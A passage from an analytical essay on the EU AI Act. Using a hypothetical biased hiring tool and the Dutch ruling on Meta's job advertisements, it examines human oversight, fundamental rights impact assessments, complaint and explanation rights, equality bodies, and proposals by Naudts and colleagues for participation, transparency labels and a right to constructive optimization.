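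Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung make a broader criticism in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a chapter in the same handbook as Naudts and Vedder's. They argue that the Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. The hiring example supports at least the point about delegation, because the software company classifies the tool, chooses the test, judges the remaining risk and signs the declaration.

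### What a human overseer would see

Article 14 requires the software company to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the tool's limits, guard against trusting its output too readily, and override that output. Under Article 26, the chain must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A recruiter with all these qualities could still miss the disparity. She reads the 480 shortlisted applications and finds them good. She doesn't see the other 1,520 unless she looks for them, and if she opens one from a rejected woman, she will probably find a plausible reason for the rejection. The disparity only appears when someone counts outcomes by sex. Article 14 mentions monitoring for anomalies, which could be read as including such a count, but it doesn't say so. Article 14 works much better against a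 single absurd decision than against a pattern spread over hundreds of reasonable-looking ones.

The chain must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the tool, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. A stronger duty follows from the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes a malfunction or other incident that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. If the chain identified the 0.6 as unlawful discrimination caused by the tool, it would arguably have to inform the provider and the authorities immediately, but an employer has little incentive to reach that conclusion about itself.

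### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 comes closest to addressing how a system will affect the people subject to it. It requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for every listed high-risk area except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

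The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the EU's AI Office. A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and since the 2026 amendments it may refer to or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires.

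The retail chain doesn't have to do any of this, because it is a private company that sells goods and isn't lending money or selling insurance. If a city council bought the same tool and got the same 0.6, it would have to carry out the assessment. The applicants face much the same risk in both cases, so the distinction is hard to defend on equality grounds. It makes more sense if the aim is to control the state and a few powerful financial institutions. The chain may still need to carry out a data protection impact assessment under another law.

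The council would also have to register its use of the tool in a public EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. Article 27 would require it to name the affected groups, but not to consult applicants or give those groups any part in the decision. The article also has no express rule on when a deployer should abandon its plan. Naudts holds that people should help shape the systems that govern their opportunities, and that some systems perhaps should not be built at all. He doesn't discuss Article 27, but his view implies that the assessment is weak.

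Much also depends on whether organisations know how to do such an assessment. None of the providers and deployers that FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, though some also checked for bias. The interviews took place before the duties applied, when many people were waiting for guidance, so they can't show that the Act has failed. Several interviewees thought clear rules would help them build better systems and compete on equal terms.

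Mantelero (2026) offers some guidance in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note that sets out a method for research projects seeking EU funding. The method separates identifying risks from analysing and managing them. The note also includes questionnaires for researchers and for the ethics experts who review them, a case study, and a section on participation. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the note isn't official EU guidance and a city council has no duty to follow it.

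### The case for lighter duties

Many people in Brussels think the Act already demands too much. The European Parliament and Council point out that most European companies are small, and in 2026 they extended several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. They also empowered the Commission to limit particular duties for AI in certain regulated products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. This is sensible for a lift or a medical device, since a second set of tests may add cost without improving safety. That reasoning has little bearing on hiring, where no product safety law gives comparable protection, and the new power doesn't cover hiring tools.

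A better argument for restraint is that other law already governs the outcome. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, finds that the Act's reliance on bias, technical requirements and processes limits it to supporting non-discrimination law. One could be fairly content with that limit. The Act wouldn't need to mention a ratio of 0.6, because the equality directives already forbid an employer from producing one through a neutral rule it can't justify.

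A rejected applicant can't see the ratio. The software company keeps its test results in a file for the authorities. Under Article 13 it must tell the chain how well the tool performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". The chain has to tell the applicant that it used a high-risk system, but it doesn't have to mention that the tool shortlisted 300 men and 180 women.

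## What can affected people do, and what does Naudts propose?

The Act lets a woman rejected by the retail chain's hiring tool complain and ask for an explanation, but it gives her no right to compensation, which she has to seek under older law.

### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a trade union could also complain about the hiring tool. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to an investigation, a reasoned decision or an appeal. Complainants have stronger rights under EU data protection law. A data protection authority has to look into a complaint to an appropriate extent, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can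 go to court.

*AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024), which Naudts co-wrote, points out that an Article 85 complaint has to concern a breach of the Act. Unequal shortlisting rates are not in themselves a breach. The applicant would have to argue, for example, that the software company failed to examine its data for bias, which is difficult because she has never seen the data.

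Some complaints will go to the EU's AI Office. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke gives the Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. The Office may act on an Article 85 complaint. If a national authority asks it to examine such a system, it must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act, but it has no such deadline for replying to an ordinary complainant.

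According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the provisions that the EU did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. Someone could therefore complain today about an employer that uses banned emotion recognition in interviews, but a complaint about the chain's shortlist would have little legal basis until December 2027.

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the deployer what role an AI system played in a decision about her and what the decision's main elements were. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The rejection of a job application would normally qualify. The employer might tell the applicant that she scored 54, that everyone on the shortlist scored above 70, and that a gap in her work history accounted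 for most of the points she missed.

That would be useful to know, especially if she suspects the rule about gaps hurts women, but it concerns only her own application. Article 86 doesn't require the chain to compare men with women or reconsider its decision. It also gives her no claim against the software company, which knows far more about the tool. And the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

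Data protection law gives affected people some recourse. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and where it allows them, it usually lets people contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The Court of Justice has read these rules broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. In February 2025, in the case of a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract, it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Article 86 of the AI Act adds most when a recruiter makes the final choice, because the data protection rules may not apply then.

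### Equality bodies and their access to documents

An equality body can look for patterns that no single applicant can see. Under the original version of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, a national body that enforces fundamental rights could request any documentation the Act requires for a listed high-risk system. It had to inform the market surveillance authority, and could ask for technical testing if the documents were not enough.

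Since the 2026 amendments, Article 77 has directed these requests to the market surveillance authority. This may cause delay, particularly if the authority is busy or doesn't see why the equality body wants the file. But the authority has full access to the provider's documentation and data sets, and can demand source code if other checks have failed. The new wording also no longer limits requests to listed high-risk systems, so an equality body could probably ask for a provider's reasons for treating its product as exempt, if the authority holds them.

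The information remains confidential, so an equality body that found the 0.6 ratio in a test report might not be allowed to share it with the applicant. It could still use the figure to decide whether to open its own inquiry. A market surveillance authority must also tell these bodies when a provider reports a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights.

An equality body's next steps depend partly on two 2024 directives, which member states had to put into national law by 19 June 2026. The directives require states to give equality bodies independence, adequate resources, and the power to investigate and take part in court proceedings. But each state can choose whether its equality body sues in its own name, sues for victims or supports a victim's own case, so the help the rejected applicant gets may depend on the country.

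### Proving discrimination in court

In a discrimination case, the applicant must first present facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate. This helps applicants a great deal once they have some facts, but those facts are difficult to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that EU law didn't entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts in her favour.

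The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to obtain. When the Commission presented it in September 2022, one of its examples of a possible claimant was a job applicant discriminated against by recruitment software. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They mainly compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, and don't allow claims for discrimination alone.

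### Facebook's job advertisements

Even so, equality law has already been applied to at least one large AI system. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint against Meta by Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which had bought Facebook advertisements for real vacancies without asking Facebook to favour either sex. Facebook's algorithm determined who saw them. Women made up 96 percent of the users who saw an advertisement for a receptionist in 2022, and 97 percent in 2023.

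The Institute applied Dutch equal treatment law, without relying on the AI Act, and found indirect sex discrimination. Facebook's delivery system had no rule against showing the vacancy to men, but the result was heavily unequal and Meta had not justified it. The complainants didn't need to show that anyone at Meta intended this or to explain how the algorithm worked.

The case also shows why such claims are rare. Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of their audience by sex, so Global Witness could measure the disparity from outside the company. A rejected job applicant can't submit many test applications to an employer and compare the results by sex. The Institute's rulings are also not binding, so the complainants would have to go to court to force Meta to change its system.

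The legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis identifies gaps in transparency, access to justice and enforcement, all of which appear in this case. A man who never saw the receptionist vacancy had no way of knowing he had missed it, it took two organisations to bring the complaint, and the ruling depended on Meta's cooperation.

Lamprinoudis and Kgomosotho place the emphasis differently, since both see the Act as support for non-discrimination law. The two positions are compatible if the documentation the Act requires reaches the people who bring claims. A bias test in the provider's file could supply the facts that shift the burden of proof, and a court might draw conclusions from a missing test. But the applicant has no general right to see the file, so much depends on whether equality bodies ask for it and what they are allowed to do with it.

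Targeted job advertising is on the Act's high-risk list, so Facebook's system may well have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. If so, the AI Office would supervise it, because the system is part of a very large online platform.

### A say in the rules

Most of Naudts's proposals concern the period before anyone has a reason to sue. In his 2024 conference paper, he bases them on four ideals from Young's theory of democracy: inclusion, political equality, reasonableness and publicity.

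Inclusion and political equality mean giving everyone a real say in the rules they live under. Naudts therefore argues that lawmakers should publicly set the general rules for data-driven systems, and that whoever applies them to a particular system should keep involving the people it affects. He wants historically disadvantaged groups to get more resources for this, since an open invitation mostly attracts people with time and confidence. For example, a city planning to score welfare claimants might pay claimants' organisations to examine the design before signing a contract.

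The Act doesn't prevent a city from doing this, but it doesn't require it either. In some areas the EU could go further without new legislation, because the Commission can adopt common specifications if suitable standards are missing. In practice, though, consultation takes time, and claimants may disagree with each other as well as with the city. A small employer buying a standard hiring tool also has little influence over its design.

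Young uses "reasonableness" to mean a willingness to listen and to change one's mind, even when people speak in anger or tell a disorderly story. The law cannot compel this willingness, but it could require a public body to hold hearings and respond to what it hears. Naudts also distrusts appeals to AI for "the common good", because they can make particular people's experiences seem like an obstacle to everyone else's interests.

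He is wary of participation too. Organisations can take people's ideas without paying or crediting them, or invite them only to claim to have considered every view. He refers to guidance by Abeba Birhane and others on making participation continuous and reciprocal, with room for disagreement. Participation must also leave open the possibility of not building the system, unlike an ordinary consultation, in which a public body has already chosen the supplier and wants comments on the interface.

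Publicity would require companies and public bodies to document who made the important decisions about a system and let others contest those decisions. Naudts gives the example of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions for training AI. Its makers took it offline in 2023 after reports of harmful content, although Birhane and colleagues had issued similar warnings in 2021. Publishing a record would achieve little if those in charge could ignore such warnings.

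Public bodies already have to register their use of listed high-risk systems, so part of this would extend an existing duty. Companies would object that publication reveals trade secrets or exposes individual engineers to harassment. The law could address some of these concerns by having companies name the responsible department or office rather than individuals, and give sensitive details to a regulator rather than publish them.

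Naudts wants public institutions to support civil society groups that can investigate and bring complaints, because most people lack the time to do this themselves, even if they have the knowledge. He would also keep individual remedies, because a person may disagree with the group that speaks for her. He acknowledges that the two approaches can conflict and leaves that problem for other work.

### Rights against the whole supply chain

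The *Amsterdam Paper* (2024), which Naudts co-wrote, makes recommendations on general-purpose models. It came out of a workshop run by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research organisation, and the Amsterdam lab where he works. AlgorithmWatch's earlier set of recommendations, *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), lists him as a participant in a July 2023 workshop by the same organisers. It notes that taking part doesn't mean endorsing every item, so the specific recommendations are the group's and not necessarily his.

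The participants wanted anyone affected by a general-purpose system to have a right to an explanation, to consult a human, to object to the system's use and to obtain an effective remedy. People would be able to exercise these rights against any company in the supply chain. If a recruitment assistant built on a large language model rejected an applicant, she could approach the model's developer as well as the employer. She could also authorise a non-profit organisation to act for her. If harm was plausible, the company would have to prove that it had done what it reasonably could to prevent that harm.

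The group also wanted developers and deployers of general-purpose models to assess the impact on fundamental rights throughout a system's life, publish the results, and involve marginalised communities. The Commission would set the method in a binding act, rather than leaving it to a technical standard. Naudts raises the same objection to standards bodies in his own work.

Only part of this reached the final Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but only from the deployer and only for listed high-risk uses. The Act also allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches. These may help borrowers but probably not job applicants, who don't apply for work as consumers. The rest would mostly need new legislation from the European Parliament and Council.

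Developers can fairly object that a company supplying a language model to thousands of firms can't know why one of them rejected a particular applicant. The recommendations partly address this by limiting each company's impact assessment to its own sphere of influence. But according to the recommendations, developers also often dictate the contract terms and can use them to push all responsibility onto their customers. A duty on developers to supply the information needed to answer a complaint would seem reasonable, but making them justify the employer's hiring decision would be much harder to defend.

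### Labels that people can act on

Naudts's most detailed work on the final Act concerns Article 50, which contains the transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-generated text. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Piasecki and colleagues think this exception could cover nearly everything a newspaper publishes, and would apply it only where a journalist has substantially transformed the text.

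Piasecki and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 Dutch adults. Each participant saw a headline about either a museum donation or immigration, with a label attributing the article to a journalist or to AI. About 60 percent agreed that they would feel manipulated if nobody told them that AI had written their news, and 21.5 percent disagreed. But the labels made no significant difference to whether people would share the article, pay for it or report it. The researchers conclude that a label alone doesn't help readers judge an article, and that readers also want to be able to respond.

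The evidence for that last point is weaker than they suggest. They describe average support for filtering articles by source, 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, as moderately high because it exceeds a midpoint of 3. But the scale's midpoint is 4, so average support was slightly below neutral. A substantial minority, about 38 percent, did want to be able to complain to the news organisation. With only about 57 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed modest effects of the labels.

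Even without the survey, there would be a reason to offer readers more than a label, because telling someone that she is dealing with AI doesn't tell her whether her rights are at stake or what she can do. Piasecki and colleagues propose ways to flag content, filter it and complain, and an explanation of what the use of AI means for the reader. Newspapers could offer all this now, and the European Commission could encourage it through guidelines and voluntary codes. In July 2026 the Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which can clarify the existing duties but can't create new rights to object. Under Article 50(7) it can also set binding common rules on detecting and labelling AI-generated content if it finds the code of practice on that subject inadequate, but those rules would only specify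 how to carry out the existing duties.

Broader disclosure also has critics. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by a technology industry association, argues that the duties must be necessary and proportionate so that they don't restrict freedom of expression. *Regulating Authenticity in Artificial Times*, a preprint that otherwise criticizes Article 50 for doing too little, adds that some people rely on AI for anonymity when they express political views. Their reliance on anonymity is a reason to limit who must disclose what, since a rule for newspapers need not apply to dissidents.

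### A right to constructive optimization

Naudts, Natali Helberger, Michael Veale and Marijn Sax make a more ambitious proposal in *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (2025), mainly about the Digital Services Act. It concerns the recommender systems that choose and rank what each user sees on very large platforms. A platform might optimise its feed for the time people spend on it. Naudts and his co-authors argue that people have a legitimate claim, as citizens as well as consumers, to have their own interests respected when platforms optimise their feeds. They base this claim on the largest platforms' public function and on Young's values of self-development and self-determination.

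The platforms would have to change what they optimise for, and the Commission, which supervises them under the Digital Services Act, would have a standard for judging the result. The Act already requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Naudts and co-authors criticise the Act's approach to recommender systems, but they also present the right they propose as a way to interpret existing rules, so regulators could adopt some of it without a new law. A right that users could enforce in court would probably need legislation.

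Existing law already gives users some control over their feeds. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta in a dispute over how Facebook and Instagram let people choose between feeds. According to a summary carried by PYMNTS, it was the first successful collective civil claim under the Digital Services Act in the Netherlands. The ruling helps users who want to leave the profiled feed, but it doesn't decide what that feed should promote for everyone who stays, which is the subject of the proposed right.

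Applied to Facebook's job advertisements, the right might require Meta to make fair access to vacancies an aim of its delivery system, alongside clicks, though this is an inference from the proposal's general terms. Such a requirement would help the man who never saw the receptionist vacancy. Being able to switch feeds doesn't help him, because he doesn't know what he missed.

It is hard to decide what counts as constructive. Fair access to job advertisements is a relatively clear aim, but people disagree about which political news helps citizens develop, and a regulator that decided this could favour its own side. Naudts and his co-authors require inclusivity, political equality, reasonableness and publicity in how platforms promote these values, which would at least allow people to challenge the choice, although someone would still have the power to make it.
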